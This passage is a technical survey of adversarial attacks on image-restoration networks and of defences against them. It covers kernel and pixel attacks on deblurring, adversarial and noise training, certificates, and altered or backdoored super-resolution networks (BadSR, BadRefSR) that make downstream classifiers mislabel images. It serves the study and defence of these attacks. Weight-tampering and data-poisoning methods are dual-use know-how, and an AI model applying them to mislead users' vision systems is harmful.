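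However, much of the effect comes from the least realistic part of the attack, which is giving some instants of the motion more weight than others. The researchers write that realistic motion blur usually weights every instant equally, and that changing the weights introduced some artefacts. With equal weights, the loss was 20.2 points. Even this version can give neighbouring pixels different patterns of motion, which a moving camera or solid object might not produce. A faster version, in which a trained network chooses the blur in one step, lowered precision by 32.5 points with unequal weights but by only 7.0 with equal weights.

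### Giving a deblurring network the wrong kernel

An attacker could also change only the kernel given to a non-blind network. The picture loses no information, so the network's result with the correct kernel is a natural baseline.

Suppose that the true kernel is k and the network receives k′. The observation without noise is k∗x, where ∗ means convolution, and

k∗x = k′∗x + (k − k′)∗x

The network therefore receives the same input as if k′ were correct and the perturbation (k − k′)∗x had been added to the blurred image. If both kernels are nonnegative and sum to 1, and k′ is k with a share t of its weight moved to other positions, the perturbation changes each pixel by at most 255t grey levels. Moving about 3% of the weight keeps the perturbation within the common budget of 8 grey levels per pixel.

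A kernel attack of this size can therefore do no more damage than the worst pixel attack with the same budget, when the network is given kernel k′ and the picture k′∗x. It will probably do less, because a 21×21 kernel has only 441 weights to change, compared with 65,536 pixels in a 256×256 picture. The perturbation is also zero in flat areas, because the weights of k − k′ add up to zero, so the errors should be concentrated around edges and texture.

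Suppose the true blur multiplies the amplitude of certain stripes by 0.01, but the kernel given to the network implies 0.005. Exact inversion then doubles the stripes, turning an amplitude of 50 grey levels into 100. If the clean picture has no such stripes, the wrong kernel can't make a linear method create them, but a pixel attack can. A neural network isn't linear, so a wrong kernel could still make it invent detail.

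Nobody appears to have tested non-blind networks against kernels chosen to do the most damage, although tests with ordinary kernel errors are common. *DWDN* (2021) describes a deep Wiener network, the same type of network that Gandikota and colleagues attacked through the pixels. With inaccurate kernels, it beat an earlier method designed for such errors by 0.7 dB, even when trained only on correct kernels. The paper calls the network robust to inaccurate kernels, but ordinary kernel errors, like random pixel noise, are not chosen to cause damage, and this type of network proved fragile under pixel attacks.

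The effect of a wrong kernel also depends on the type of blur. *Uncertainty-Aware Unsupervised Image Deblurring with Deep Residual Prior* (2022) tested several methods with wrong kernel parameters for motion, Gaussian and defocus blur. Methods trained on large datasets did well on motion blur but poorly on the other two, which the paper attributes to blurs and images unlike those in the training data. A kernel attack could also exploit this weakness, so a test should separate sensitivity to a wrong kernel from difficulty with a kernel unlike those used in training.

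### Super-resolution kernels and measurement matrices

Super-resolution raises the same two possibilities, because the small picture is made by blurring and then discarding pixels. *Kernelized Back-Projection Networks for Blind Super Resolution* (2023) distinguishes networks that assume one fixed degradation, usually bicubic shrinking, from networks that use a kernel. Some networks that use a kernel are given it, and others estimate it from the small picture. An attack on the pixels might therefore also work by distorting the kernel estimate, though none of the super-resolution attacks described earlier was designed to.

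Wang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Kernel Adversarial Learning for Real-world Image Super-resolution*, came close to choosing blur adversarially, but did so for training. They trained one network to shrink pictures in a way that makes a super-resolution network fail. Its objective also rewards small pictures that resemble real ones, and another network is trained to tell the two apart.

The shrinking network produces a picture without an explicit kernel, so nothing forces it to behave like a blur. In the published example, it mainly changed the colours and distorted some texture. A nonnegative kernel that sums to 1, applied equally to all three colour channels, would leave the colour of a flat area unchanged. The network may still provide useful training examples, since real cameras also differ in colour and noise, but it doesn't test how a super-resolution network responds to realistic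 blur alone.

In compressive sensing, the corresponding target is the measurement matrix A. If the reconstruction assumes A′ instead, the error acts like a measurement perturbation of (A − A′)x. Attacks usually omit this mismatch. Darestani and colleagues kept A fixed and perturbed the measurements, and *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* defines adversarial robustness in the same way.

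Realistic constraints on an attack depend on the instrument. In a single-pixel camera that can only block or pass light, each weight of a pattern must lie between 0 and 1, but the weights needn't add up to 1. In MRI, each row of the measurement matrix corresponds to one frequency. If the scanner measures a slightly different frequency, the whole row changes, so an attack that changes each entry independently could introduce errors that this fault can't cause.

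*Signal Recovery in Perturbed Fourier Compressed Sensing* (2017) presents a method that corrects errors in a Fourier measurement matrix while it reconstructs the signal. The method avoids the common approximation that these errors have a linear effect, which can be quite inaccurate unless the errors are small. An attack on the matrix would also need to avoid this approximation, because the worst perturbation under it may not be the worst for the real instrument.

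## Experiments with more robust training and design

Developers can try to make a restorer harder to attack by changing its training, its internal design or the way it samples its output. Several of these changes reduce the damage from attacks but usually lower restoration quality on ordinary images. However, a defence can look strong because the attack was weak. In a fair test, the attack computes gradients through the whole defended system, averages them over any random steps, and continues until the damage levels off. Few published tests meet all these conditions.

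### Training against the worst perturbation

Ordinary training minimises the average error of the restored images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst errors that an attacker can cause within the perturbation budget:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖f(y + δ) − x‖² ]

Here θ stands for the weights of the restorer f, and the average is over the training pairs of clean image x and observation y. In each round, the developer attacks the current network on a small batch of images, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the attacked inputs. Each round needs new perturbations because the old ones may no longer be the worst for the changed network. Each attack step requires another gradient computation, so developers often train with single-step attacks and use longer ones for testing.

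The adversarial training objective can be impossible to satisfy, because a permitted perturbation may turn the observation of one clean image into that of a quite different one. With squared error, the best compromise is an average of the two clean images, which is one reason adversarially trained restorers tend to produce blurrier images.

### Hybrid adversarial training

Yan trained denoisers on a mixture of two aims:

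loss = ½ · [ 1/(1 + α) · ‖f(y) − x‖² + α/(1 + α) · ‖f(y) − f(y + δ)‖² ]

The first term rewards accurate denoising of ordinary noisy images. The second rewards nearly the same output with and without the perturbation δ, which comes from the zero-mean attack. Setting α to zero gives ordinary training, while a very large α leaves the true image with almost no influence on training. The best results came with α at 1 or 2.

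The two terms together limit the error under attack, even though the second doesn't include the true image x. By the triangle inequality, the distance from f(y + δ) to x is at most the sum of the two distances in the loss, so the squared error under attack is at most twice the sum of their squares.

Yan trained the network DnCNN with a one-step attack at a strength of 5 grey levels, and tested it with five steps. These are the PSNR values in decibels on Set68, a collection of 68 greyscale photographs. The strengths of the Gaussian and adversarial noise add up to 15 grey levels in every column:

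| Training | No attack | Attack of 3 levels | Attack of 5 levels | Attack of 7 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.68 | 27.98 | 26.66 | 26.08 |
| Adversarial images only | 31.53 | 28.74 | 27.43 | 26.68 |
| Hybrid | 31.36 | 29.52 | 28.34 | 27.34 |

Hybrid training gave a modest gain of 1.26 dB under the strongest attack but lowered performance by 0.32 dB without an attack. The error under attack fell from about 12.7 to 11.0 grey levels, compared with 6.9 for the same network on purely Gaussian noise. By the earlier estimate, the noisy input is only about 10.6 levels from the clean image, so the hybrid network still didn't improve the attacked pictures.

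The advantage over plain adversarial training was smaller on colour photographs. Hybrid training scored 28.80 dB under the strongest attack, compared with 28.63 dB for plain adversarial training, and also did slightly better without an attack.

DnCNN is deterministic and the attacker had its gradients, so nothing obvious would have hindered the attack. But the attack ran for only five steps, and the thesis doesn't report a longer one. Networks trained with one-step attacks sometimes learn to resist short attacks without becoming robust to longer ones.

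The results on real camera noise are more impressive. Developers of denoisers often have clean pictures but no matching noisy ones from the camera, so Yan trained only on synthetic Gaussian noise and tested on real photographs. On SIDD, a set of smartphone pictures, hybrid training raised PSNR to 33.44 dB, from 27.20 dB with ordinary training. A network trained on real pairs of noisy and clean pictures scored only slightly higher, at 33.50 dB.

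Yan attributes this gain to adversarial robustness, arguing that the attack exposes the network to many kinds of noise around each training image. However, plain adversarial training scored only 27.08 dB on SIDD, slightly below ordinary training. On two other sets of real photographs, it gained about 0.9 dB, while hybrid training gained 1.96 and 2.70 dB. The hybrid loss therefore helps in some way beyond exposing the network to attacks. The gain also faded when the training attack exceeded about 7 grey levels, possibly because such noise looks too unlike camera noise.

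These experiments cover only denoising, and Yan leaves deblurring to future work. Agnihotri and colleagues have since used plain adversarial training for deblurring. Before Yan's work, Raj and colleagues had trained compressive-sensing networks against a second network.

### Random noise instead of an attack

Adding random noise to the training inputs is much cheaper than attacking them. In a linear reconstruction, its effect is easy to calculate. Take a pattern that the forward operator multiplies by h, and let s be the average power of the noise divided by that of the pattern. The reconstruction with the smallest average error multiplies the measurement by

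h / (h² + s)

This is the regularised filter described earlier, with s in place of λ. More training noise makes the filter more cautious.

In pure denoising, h is 1 for every pattern. If all patterns are equally strong, the filter multiplies the whole picture by one factor, 1/(1 + s). Raj and colleagues analysed a linear version of adversarial training, which also uses a single factor in this case. Training with the right amount of random noise therefore gives exactly the same result as training against an attack.

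Adversarial training and training with random noise differ when the forward operator weakens some patterns more than others. Suppose it multiplies three patterns by 1, 0.07 and 0.02. With the settings used earlier for Raj's formula, adversarial training magnifies measurements by at most 8.7 and keeps 61% of the second pattern and 17% of the third. Random noise can be tuned to match both the maximum magnification and the 61%, but then keeps only 11% of the third pattern. Random noise is therefore a good substitute for adversarial training in this simple denoising problem, but a less efficient one in deblurring or compressive sensing.

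The ordinary DnCNN in the table above was trained with Gaussian noise of up to 25 grey levels, yet it lost 5.6 dB when the attack supplied just 7 of the 15 levels. But training with noise clearly helped the compressive-sensing networks of Genzel and colleagues, so it is a sensible baseline for more elaborate defences. It also can't hide gradients from an attacker, because the trained network has no random step.

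### Designs that avoid aliasing

Many restoration networks repeatedly shrink and enlarge their internal feature maps. If a network shrinks a map by keeping every second value, the row 100, 140, 100, 140 becomes 100, 100, and a fine stripe pattern turns into a flat area. This is called aliasing, and an attacker can use it to change coarse content with fine patterns.

Removing the fine patterns before shrinking would prevent aliasing, but deblurring needs them. *Beware of Aliases* uses a Fourier transform to separate coarse from fine patterns. The coarse part shrinks without aliasing, the fine part shrinks in the usual way, and the network learns how to mix the two. Enlarging follows the same steps in reverse. These changes, which the paper calls BoA, require no adversarial training.

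The following PSNR values, in decibels, are for deblurring the GoPro test images, with a budget of about 8/255:

| Network | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | CosPGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restormer | 31.99 | 7.58 | 7.59 |
| New shrinking step only | 29.95 | 9.45 | 9.44 |
| New enlarging step only | 30.11 | 10.09 | 10.09 |
| Both steps (BoA-Restormer) | 26.99 | 18.86 | 21.00 |
| NAFNet | 32.87 | 5.95 | 5.81 |
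| BoA-NAFNet | 29.58 | 13.04 | 13.00 |

Neither change alone did much for Restormer, but both together greatly reduced the damage. They also lowered PSNR without an attack by 5 dB, raising the error from 6.4 to 11.4 grey levels. Adversarial training of Restormer gave better results both without an attack (30.25 dB) and under 20 steps of CosPGD (21.58 dB). For NAFNet, the two approaches performed about equally well.

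The recipe also doesn't work reliably across networks and tasks. Making both changes to NAFNet gave only 5.12 dB under attack, and the NAFNet version in the table also drops the fine patterns from 30% of training batches. In denoising, where the network should remove fine noise anyway, BoA-Restormer gained only 0.3 dB under 20-step PGD, and BoA-NAFNet lost 3.4 dB.

The attacks used the gradients of the modified networks, so they were adapted to the defence in that respect. PGD did almost the same damage to BoA-Restormer after 20 steps as after 10. It may have nearly reached the worst perturbation, or it may have been stuck. Random restarts would help distinguish the two.

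### Unfolding networks

*Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers* (2025) tests whether adversarial training can make a compressive-sensing algorithm more stable without changing its structure. The main experiments use ISTA, which alternates a correction towards the measurements with a threshold that sets small values to zero. Its unfolded version, LISTA, has five layers, each of which computes

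xₜ₊₁ = threshold( Mₜxₜ + Bₜy )

where training chooses the matrices M and B and the threshold.

Thresholding never increases the distance between two vectors. A change in y therefore enters at each layer with a magnification of at most ‖Bₜ‖, and every later layer multiplies it by at most its own ‖M‖. (The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector.) Adding up the contributions gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the network:

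C = Σₜ ‖Bₜ‖ · (product of ‖Mⱼ‖ over all later layers j)

If every ‖B‖ is 0.2 and every ‖M‖ is 1.2, five layers give a bound of about 1.5. Reducing ‖M‖ to 0.8 lowers the bound to about 0.7.

Ordinary training made LISTA more sensitive to attack than ISTA, whereas adversarial training made it less sensitive than ISTA and reduced its Lipschitz bound. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unattacked measurements, but this loss was about ten times smaller than the damage an attack typically caused. With ADMM, another iterative algorithm, even ordinary training of the unfolded version improved robustness, so the effect of unfolding on stability depends on both the algorithm and the training.

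The comparison between ISTA and LISTA needs some caution because the attack may have understated ISTA's weakness. ISTA ran until it converged, and computing gradients through many thresholding steps can be difficult, since a threshold passes no gradient for values it sets to zero. The comparison between the two training methods is more reliable because both networks have five layers, although the robust network was tested on the same type of attack it was trained on.

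The experiments tested compressive sensing on synthetic vectors with 5 nonzero values out of 1,500, using 256 measurements. Natural images are much less sparse.

### Distributionally robust training

Adversarial training gives the attacker the same budget for every image. Distributionally robust training instead limits the average change over the whole data distribution, so the attacker can leave most measurements alone and change a few substantially. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (2026) lets the attacker change the measurements but not the clean images. These changes cover noise and errors in the forward operator.

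In practice, the training perturbs each measurement with several random draws and combines the resulting errors as

T · log( average of exp(error / T) )

The formula gives nearly the ordinary average of the errors when T is large and nearly the largest error when T is small. If five draws produce errors of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, their average is 2, but the formula with T = 1 gives 4.4, so the network learns mostly from the most harmful draw.

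Random noise rarely points in a damaging direction, so even the most harmful of five draws is usually far from an adversarial perturbation. The method is therefore closer to noise training than to training against PGD.

The tests also used random noise, and when it was high the new networks deblurred handwritten digits and small colour photographs better than ordinary ones. They also did better on four unfamiliar blur kernels, including motion blur. In one comparison, letting the adversary make a larger change improved the network's results at high noise but made its pictures smoother at low noise, which is the familiar trade-off between accuracy and stability.

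These results don't show how the networks would respond to an attack, because the paper measured stability by adding small random perturbations. The CT results show another weakness of this measure. The ordinary network looked more stable in those tests, probably because it blurred all inputs into similar pictures.

### Lipschitz-controlled flow matching

Flow matching is related to diffusion. A network learns a velocity for every pixel, and following these velocities gradually turns a starting image into a clean one. In *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration*, Hotegni, Sonntag and colleagues (2026) tried to limit how quickly two nearby images can drift apart during this process.

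If the velocities at two images differ by at most ρ times the distance between them, that distance can grow by a factor of at most e^ρ over one unit of time, or about 2.7 for ρ = 1 and 7.4 for ρ = 2. This bound covers restorers that start from the degraded picture with some noise added. If the flow starts from pure noise and receives the degraded picture as an extra input, the developer also has to limit how strongly the velocity changes with that input.

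The defence, LipsFlower, combines a network design that constrains each layer with a training penalty. During training, a gradient search looks for perturbations that change the velocity a lot relative to their size. The penalty applies only when this ratio exceeds a threshold, so the network can still make the large changes that restoration requires.

The researchers tested it on 3,000 degraded face images. "Gain" is the size of the output change divided by the size of the input change, for perturbations with a root-mean-square of at most about 2.6 grey levels.

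| Flow | Version | Mean gain | Largest gain | Loss of PSNR without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from degraded picture | ordinary | 0.52 | 1.74 | |
| | LipsFlower | 0.47 | 1.16 | 0.31 dB |
| Starts from pure noise | ordinary | 0.23 | 0.95 | |
| | LipsFlower | 0.26 | 0.56 | 2.32 dB |

LipsFlower reduced the largest gain in both cases, but when the flow started from pure noise, the mean gain rose slightly and image quality dropped noticeably. PMRF, an existing flow method without these controls, already had a mean gain of 0.47, but its largest gain was 2.91.

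The main weakness of this evidence is the attack, which didn't use gradients. In each of 20 rounds, it compared the outputs for two nearby inputs and used them to estimate how to change the picture. Those 40 queries can explore very little of the input space, because a 512×512 colour image has 786,432 values. A white-box attack through all the steps of the flow might find much larger gains and might change the ranking of the methods.

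Hotegni and colleagues kept the random numbers the same before and after each perturbation, so randomness didn't hide the effect. Their task is broader than deblurring or super-resolution alone, because the face images combined blur, shrinking, noise and compression.

### Diffusion samplers and outliers

A few wildly wrong measurements can dominate the correction that Diffusion Posterior Sampling makes at each step. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems*, therefore multiply each measurement's contribution by a weight

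w = 1 / √(1 + r²/c²)

where r is the difference between the predicted and recorded values of that measurement and c sets the threshold. With c = 10, a difference of 1 keeps almost its full weight, while a difference of 100 gets a weight of about 0.1. The weighted difference w·r can never exceed c, however wrong the measurement is.

On blurred faces with random outliers, the method improved LPIPS from 0.32 to 0.25. LPIPS uses a recognition network to measure how different two images are, so lower is better. With ordinary Gaussian noise, the protection barely affected quality, and LPIPS was 0.17 with and without it. The method also worked with three other diffusion samplers.

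Outliers are nearly the opposite of a typical adversarial perturbation, which changes many pixels slightly. If an attack created a difference of 8 grey levels at every pixel, c would also be 8, because the method sets c from the typical size of the differences. Every pixel would then get a weight of 0.71, so the weights would not separate the attack from the picture. Yang and colleagues did not test adversarial perturbations, so their experiments show robustness to faulty measurements rather than to attacks.

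*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses detail that the diffusion model invents without support from the measurements. At each step, the sampler shifts the unfinished image slightly against the direction of the model's update, computes a new update from the shifted image, and applies it to the unshifted one. This improved both PSNR and LPIPS on blurred faces. The experiments perturbed only the sampler's intermediate images, not the measurements, so they don't test adversarial robustness either.

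Diffusion models can also clean the input before another network restores it. *Adversarial Purification and Fine-tuning for Robust UDC Image Restoration* adds noise to a picture from an under-display camera, removes it with a diffusion model, and passes the result to the restorer. This cleaning also changes the degradation that the restorer was trained to remove, so the paper fine-tunes the restorer on cleaned pictures.

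A diffusion-based defence is especially hard to test fairly, because an attack adapted to it has to compute gradients through every diffusion step as well as the restorer. Withstanding an attack on the restorer alone would be little evidence that the defence can withstand an adapted one.

### What a certificate can guarantee

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the output by more than a stated amount. The limit for bicubic interpolation described earlier is a simple example.

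The Lipschitz bound for LISTA is a certificate of the same kind. If C is 1.5, a measurement perturbation of length 0.1 can't move the reconstruction by more than 0.15, whatever attack produced it. But the paper reports the bound only relative to that of the ordinary network, so the reader can't tell how much the reconstruction could still change. Such bounds can also become very loose. In standard ISTA with fewer measurements than unknowns, the null space keeps ‖M‖ at 1 or more, so the bound grows with every step.

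LipsFlower gives the worst-case growth as e^ρ but does not prove a value for ρ. Its training searches for large gains, which can only give a lower bound on ρ. Hotegni and colleagues state that their method gives no global Lipschitz guarantee.

Other guarantees concern average error or the distribution of restored images, rather than the change in one picture. The distributionally robust framework bounds the worst average error over a set of data distributions, so a single image can still be restored very badly. For linear problems, Yang and colleagues prove that outliers of any size can change the distribution of restored images only by a limited amount. The result also covers measurements chosen by an attacker, but the limit may be too large to rule out a serious change in the picture.

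Randomised smoothing, a standard way to certify classifiers, can also give a bound for each restored pixel. It averages the restorer's outputs over many copies of the input with added Gaussian noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the perturbation has length d, the exact average at any output pixel changes by at most

255 · (2Φ(d / 2σ) − 1)

grey levels, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 25, changing one input pixel by 5 levels can therefore change an output pixel by at most about 20. But changing every pixel of a 256×256 greyscale image by 8 levels gives d = 2,048, and the bound rises to practically the full 255. The certificate then says nothing useful about the budget that most attack experiments use, and the averaging would also blur fine detail.

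## What happens when another model uses the restored image

A restored image often goes first to another program, such as a classifier or an object detector. If f is the restorer and g is this downstream model, the system's output for an observation y is g(f(y)). This output can be wrong because f makes ordinary mistakes, because an attacker has perturbed y, or because someone has tampered with f itself.

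### Why PSNR is a poor guide to the label

Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and picks one of two labels depending on whether the total exceeds a threshold. An error e in the restored image changes the total by w·e, where w is the list of weights, so only the part of the error that points along w matters. For random noise in a 256×256 greyscale image, this part is typically only about 1/256 of the error's size, as explained earlier. A random error of 16 grey levels (a PSNR of 24 dB) therefore shifts the total about as much as an error of 1/16 of a level that points exactly along w (72 dB).

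Real classifiers aren't linear, but for small errors the gradient of the classifier's score plays the role of w. Restoration errors tend to occur around edges and texture, which classifiers also use, rather than at random.

The restorer can also magnify a perturbation before the classifier receives it. EDSR magnified perturbations about 16 times in the 2019 tests. A classifier that changes its label when its input changes by 4 grey levels might therefore do so when the small image changes by a quarter of a level. This is the worst case, since it requires the classifier to be sensitive to the pattern that the restorer magnifies most. *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025) applies this Lipschitz view to a restorer followed by a detector. Without an attack, its method improved detection on real hazy and dark photographs by 2.0 to 2.9 points of mean average precision (mAP), a score out of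 100 for finding the right objects in the right places.

Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) proved in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* that a restorer can't minimise pixel error, unnatural appearance and classification error at once. This holds both for a fixed classifier and for the best possible classifier of the restored images.

For example, suppose a blurred digit is a 3 with probability 60% and an 8 with probability 40%. The weighted average of the two has the smallest expected squared error but looks like neither digit. A restorer that draws each digit at its correct rate produces natural-looking digits, but it draws the wrong one 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6). Always drawing a 3 lowers this to 40%, but the restorer then never produces an 8.

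### Mistakes without an attacker

In *Noise-Free One-Step LoRA for Task-Driven Image Restoration with Diffusion Priors*, Kim and Lee (2026) measured both the quality of restored images and how well a downstream network performed on them. They degraded photographs artificially, restored them with several methods, and trained a separate downstream network for each method. The methods included SwinIR, a transformer trained for pixel accuracy; DiffBIR, a diffusion model; and NOLA-IR, their own diffusion-based restorer, which they trained together with the downstream network.

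| Images used | Bird species: accuracy (%) | Bird species: PSNR (dB) | Object detection: mAP | Object detection: PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 82.5 | | 37.1 | |
| Degraded, not restored | 46.0 | 22.01 | training failed | 20.07 |
| SwinIR | 58.2 | 23.96 | 19.4 | 20.92 |
| DiffBIR | 60.6 | 21.69 | 22.8 | 18.11 |
| NOLA-IR | 69.3 | 22.49 | 32.0 | 19.75 |

DiffBIR's restored images had a lower PSNR than the degraded inputs. The downstream networks still performed better on them than on SwinIR's images, which had the highest PSNR.

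More natural-looking images don't guarantee better detection either. When Kim and Lee added GAN training to NOLA-IR, its FID improved from 17.19 to 12.32. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, so lower is better. But detection fell from 32.1 to 31.2 mAP. Adding another training term, which kept the features used by the detector stable, recovered nearly all of this small loss.

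Random sampling causes another kind of error. In one example, EDTR, an earlier diffusion restorer, produced two different results from the same degraded photograph of a cat. One had the cat's mouth and whiskers, while the other had something like a dog's nose.

Kim and Lee measured the effect on segmentation using the mean overlap between predicted and true regions. EDTR scored 57.3 with one run and 58.5 when they combined the predictions from four runs. NOLA-IR, which uses no random noise, scored 62.9.

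The two models differ in other ways too, so the gap of 4.4 points isn't all due to randomness. A more controlled comparison changed only the noise from random sampling. Removing it raised the score from 60.1 to 62.6 when the developers adapted the diffusion model with LoRA, which makes small trainable changes to the model's weights. Removing it lowered the score from 56.8 to 54.3 when they used a ControlNet-style adapter, which leaves those weights unchanged and guides the model through an added branch.

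Removing the randomness might also make a restorer easier to attack, because the perception-robustness theorem then applies to it. Kim and Lee did find the LoRA version less sensitive to input noise than the ControlNet version, but they used Gaussian noise, so their result is weak evidence of robustness to a deliberate attack.

Restoration can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In one example from *TaskGuard* (2026), a detector correctly found a cow in a degraded photograph, but after restoration it reported a horse with higher confidence. Restoration helped in another example, where the detector missed every object in the degraded picture and found them all in the restored one.

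*TaskGuard* therefore decides for each picture whether to accept the restored version. It compares the restorer's change with the detector's gradient, much like the product w·e in the linear example. It can then keep the degraded picture if the restorer has changed something the detector depends on.

*Restore What Matters* (2026) describes similar cases in face recognition through turbulent air. In one, the restored face looked better but matched the right person less well. In another, the picture looked no different, but the correct match fell far down the list of candidates. The examples were selected, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

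### Perturbations that pass through the restorer

An attacker who knows both networks can use gradients through g and f together to search for a small δ that makes g(f(y + δ)) wrong. The restored image doesn't have to look bad. Genzel and colleagues fooled a digit classifier this way with reconstructions that a person could still read. The altered speed-limit sign in the deblurring experiments, however, would mislead people too.

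In *When Deep Fool Meets Deep Prior* (2018), Yin and colleagues designed three such attacks on super-resolution, one each against programs that classify the enlarged picture, caption it, and redraw it in a different artistic style. They also tried to keep the small picture almost as useful as before, so that the harm would appear only after super-resolution. Checking the small picture with a classifier might therefore reveal nothing.

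Rajabi, Abbasi and colleagues (2022) asked in *Adversarial Images Against Super-Resolution Convolutional Neural Networks for Free* whether an attacker needs any knowledge of the restorer. Their attacker is someone who shares small photographs online and doesn't want a face-recognition company to enlarge them and identify the faces. The attacker perturbs the full-size photograph to fool ordinary classifiers, shrinks it by averaging blocks of pixels, and shares the small version. Super-resolution is meant to rebuild the full-size photograph, so it may rebuild the perturbation as well.

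Clarifai, a commercial service that recognises celebrities, recognised between 33% and 87% of the enlarged faces without a perturbation, depending on the super-resolution network. With a perturbation, it recognised less than 2% in every case, although it still found a face in more than 99% of the pictures. But the perturbation was visible, and the enlarged faces no longer looked much like the originals. The result is useful for privacy but shows little about attacks that nobody would notice.

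Rajabi and colleagues tested fainter perturbations on ImageNet photographs, computing them on one classifier, ResNet101, and applying them to another, ResNet152. At the largest size, 5% of the pixel range, the perturbation fooled ResNet152 on 75.5% of pictures after shrinking and fourfold enlargement with a network called CAR. When they added the same perturbation to pictures that CAR had already enlarged, it fooled ResNet152 on only 31.3%.

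CAR therefore made the attack stronger, probably because the perturbation also disrupted the enlargement. When RCAN enlarged the images twofold, the two figures were almost equal (77.7% and 77.2%), so the extra effect depends on the network or the enlargement factor.

### Super-resolution models with altered weights

Developers often download a trained restorer instead of training their own. In *The Double-edged Sword of Data-driven Super-Resolution*, a team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory studied what could happen if someone had altered the downloaded weights. The altered networks still enlarged pictures, but changed them so that a classifier would label war planes as tractor-trailers.

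The team altered three networks and tested them with a YOLOv11 classifier that chose among either 5 or 20 classes. PSNR is measured against the true full-size images.

| Network | Classes | PSNR, ordinary weights | PSNR, altered weights | War planes labelled as tractor-trailers | War planes given any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRCNN | 5 | 26.59 | 25.99 | 82% | 82% |
| EDSR | 5 | 27.50 | 26.31 | 68% | 68% |
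| SwinIR | 5 | 27.34 | 27.59 | 80% | 80% |
| SRCNN | 20 | 26.12 | 23.44 | 24% | 40% |
| EDSR | 20 | 26.85 | 20.33 | 14% | 34% |
| SwinIR | 20 | 26.05 | 20.57 | 26% | 60% |

With the ordinary networks, the classifier mistook 4% of war planes for tractor-trailers in the 5-class test and none in the 20-class test.

In the 5-class test, PSNR would not have revealed the attack on SwinIR, because the altered network scored slightly higher than the ordinary one. The classifier also still labelled 97% to 98% of the other pictures correctly. With 20 classes, the attack was less precise and left visible artefacts and distorted colours. According to the team's later paper on detection, they have since made the attack less visible and more effective on larger sets of classes.

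The percentages are rough because each test used only 50 pictures of war planes. A measured rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 67% to 89%, so the differences between the three networks in the 5-class test may be due to chance. The team tested one pair of classes and one type of classifier, and didn't check whether further training on clean pictures would remove the effect.

This attack's weakness is that it acts on every picture of a war plane, so a developer could detect it by testing the whole system on labelled pictures and checking the accuracy for each class. Average accuracy would be less useful, especially with many classes. If one class in 1,000 lost 80 points of accuracy, the average would fall by only 0.08 points.

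In September 2026, the team's *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* described an automatic check. It measures how much power an enlarged picture has in each of 256 frequency bands, from coarse to fine, and a trained classifier uses these measurements to classify the picture as coming from an ordinary or an altered network. The check needs no access to the downstream model. When trained and tested on the same type of network, it was right for 84.5% of pictures from SRCNN, 97.0% from EDSR and 96.2% from SwinIR.

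When trained on two types of network and tested on the third, the check still reached 96.6% on EDSR and 86.4% on SwinIR, but it classified every altered SRCNN picture as clean. The altered EDSR and SwinIR networks add power in the finest bands, while the altered SRCNN mostly has less power there than the ordinary one. A check that has learned to look for extra fine detail will therefore miss the altered SRCNN.

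Training on all three types raised accuracy on SRCNN to 85.6%, so the check can learn this pattern from examples. But a developer may not have examples of the attack they will face. The tests also didn't include an attacker who knew about the check and tried to keep the spectrum normal.

### Backdoors in super-resolution

A backdoored network works normally unless its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, so testing it on ordinary labelled pictures may not reveal the backdoor.

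*BadSR* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker can only publish a training set with some altered pictures. Earlier backdoor attacks paired altered inputs with an obviously wrong full-size picture, which someone checking the data could spot. In *BadSR*, the full-size pictures still resemble the originals, with a PSNR of about 29 dB, compared with 5 dB for an earlier method.

The researchers backdoored five super-resolution networks and passed the enlarged pictures to three classifiers and three detectors. When the trigger was present, the classifiers made errors on 67% to 79% of pictures, and the detectors failed on 62% to 70%. When it was absent, classification accuracy was 1.4 to 4.3 percentage points lower than with networks that had no backdoor.

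These results don't show how much of the harm comes from the backdoor. The trigger is itself a perturbation designed to make a substitute super-resolution network fail, so it might also degrade the output of a clean network. Guo and colleagues report downstream results for clean networks only on ordinary pictures. Testing clean networks on pictures with the trigger would separate the trigger's own effect from the backdoor's.

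*BadRefSR* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts a trigger in the photo given to reference-based super-resolution networks, so that the backdoored network outputs a picture chosen by the attacker. The paper doesn't test a downstream model, but replacing the whole picture would presumably mislead one.

The attack worked well on the MASA-SR network with some triggers. On the CUFED5 dataset, the most effective trigger produced an output with a PSNR of 30.8 dB against the attacker's picture, where a higher value means a closer match. On the TTSR network, no trigger exceeded 16.3 dB on any dataset, and most stayed below 15 dB.

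Yang and colleagues write that most triggers compromised the models, which seems overstated for TTSR. The backdoor also sometimes caused obvious damage without a trigger. One version of MASA-SR fell from 29.10 to 15.38 dB on ordinary comic-book pages, a drop that a routine quality test would catch.

### Super-resolution as a defence

Some researchers try to protect a classifier by passing its input through a restorer first. In *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Mustafa, Khan and colleagues removed some noise from the attacked picture and then doubled its size with EDSR. They argued that adversarial pictures lie outside the set of natural images and that super-resolution moves them back into it.

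The table gives the percent accuracy of the Inception-v3 classifier on 1,000 pictures from a 2017 competition. An "aware" attacker knows both the noise-removal step and the super-resolution network.

| Attack | Budget | No defence | Defence, unaware attacker | Defence, aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 95.9 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| FGSM (one step) | 2/255 | 22.1 | 87.5 | 60.7 |
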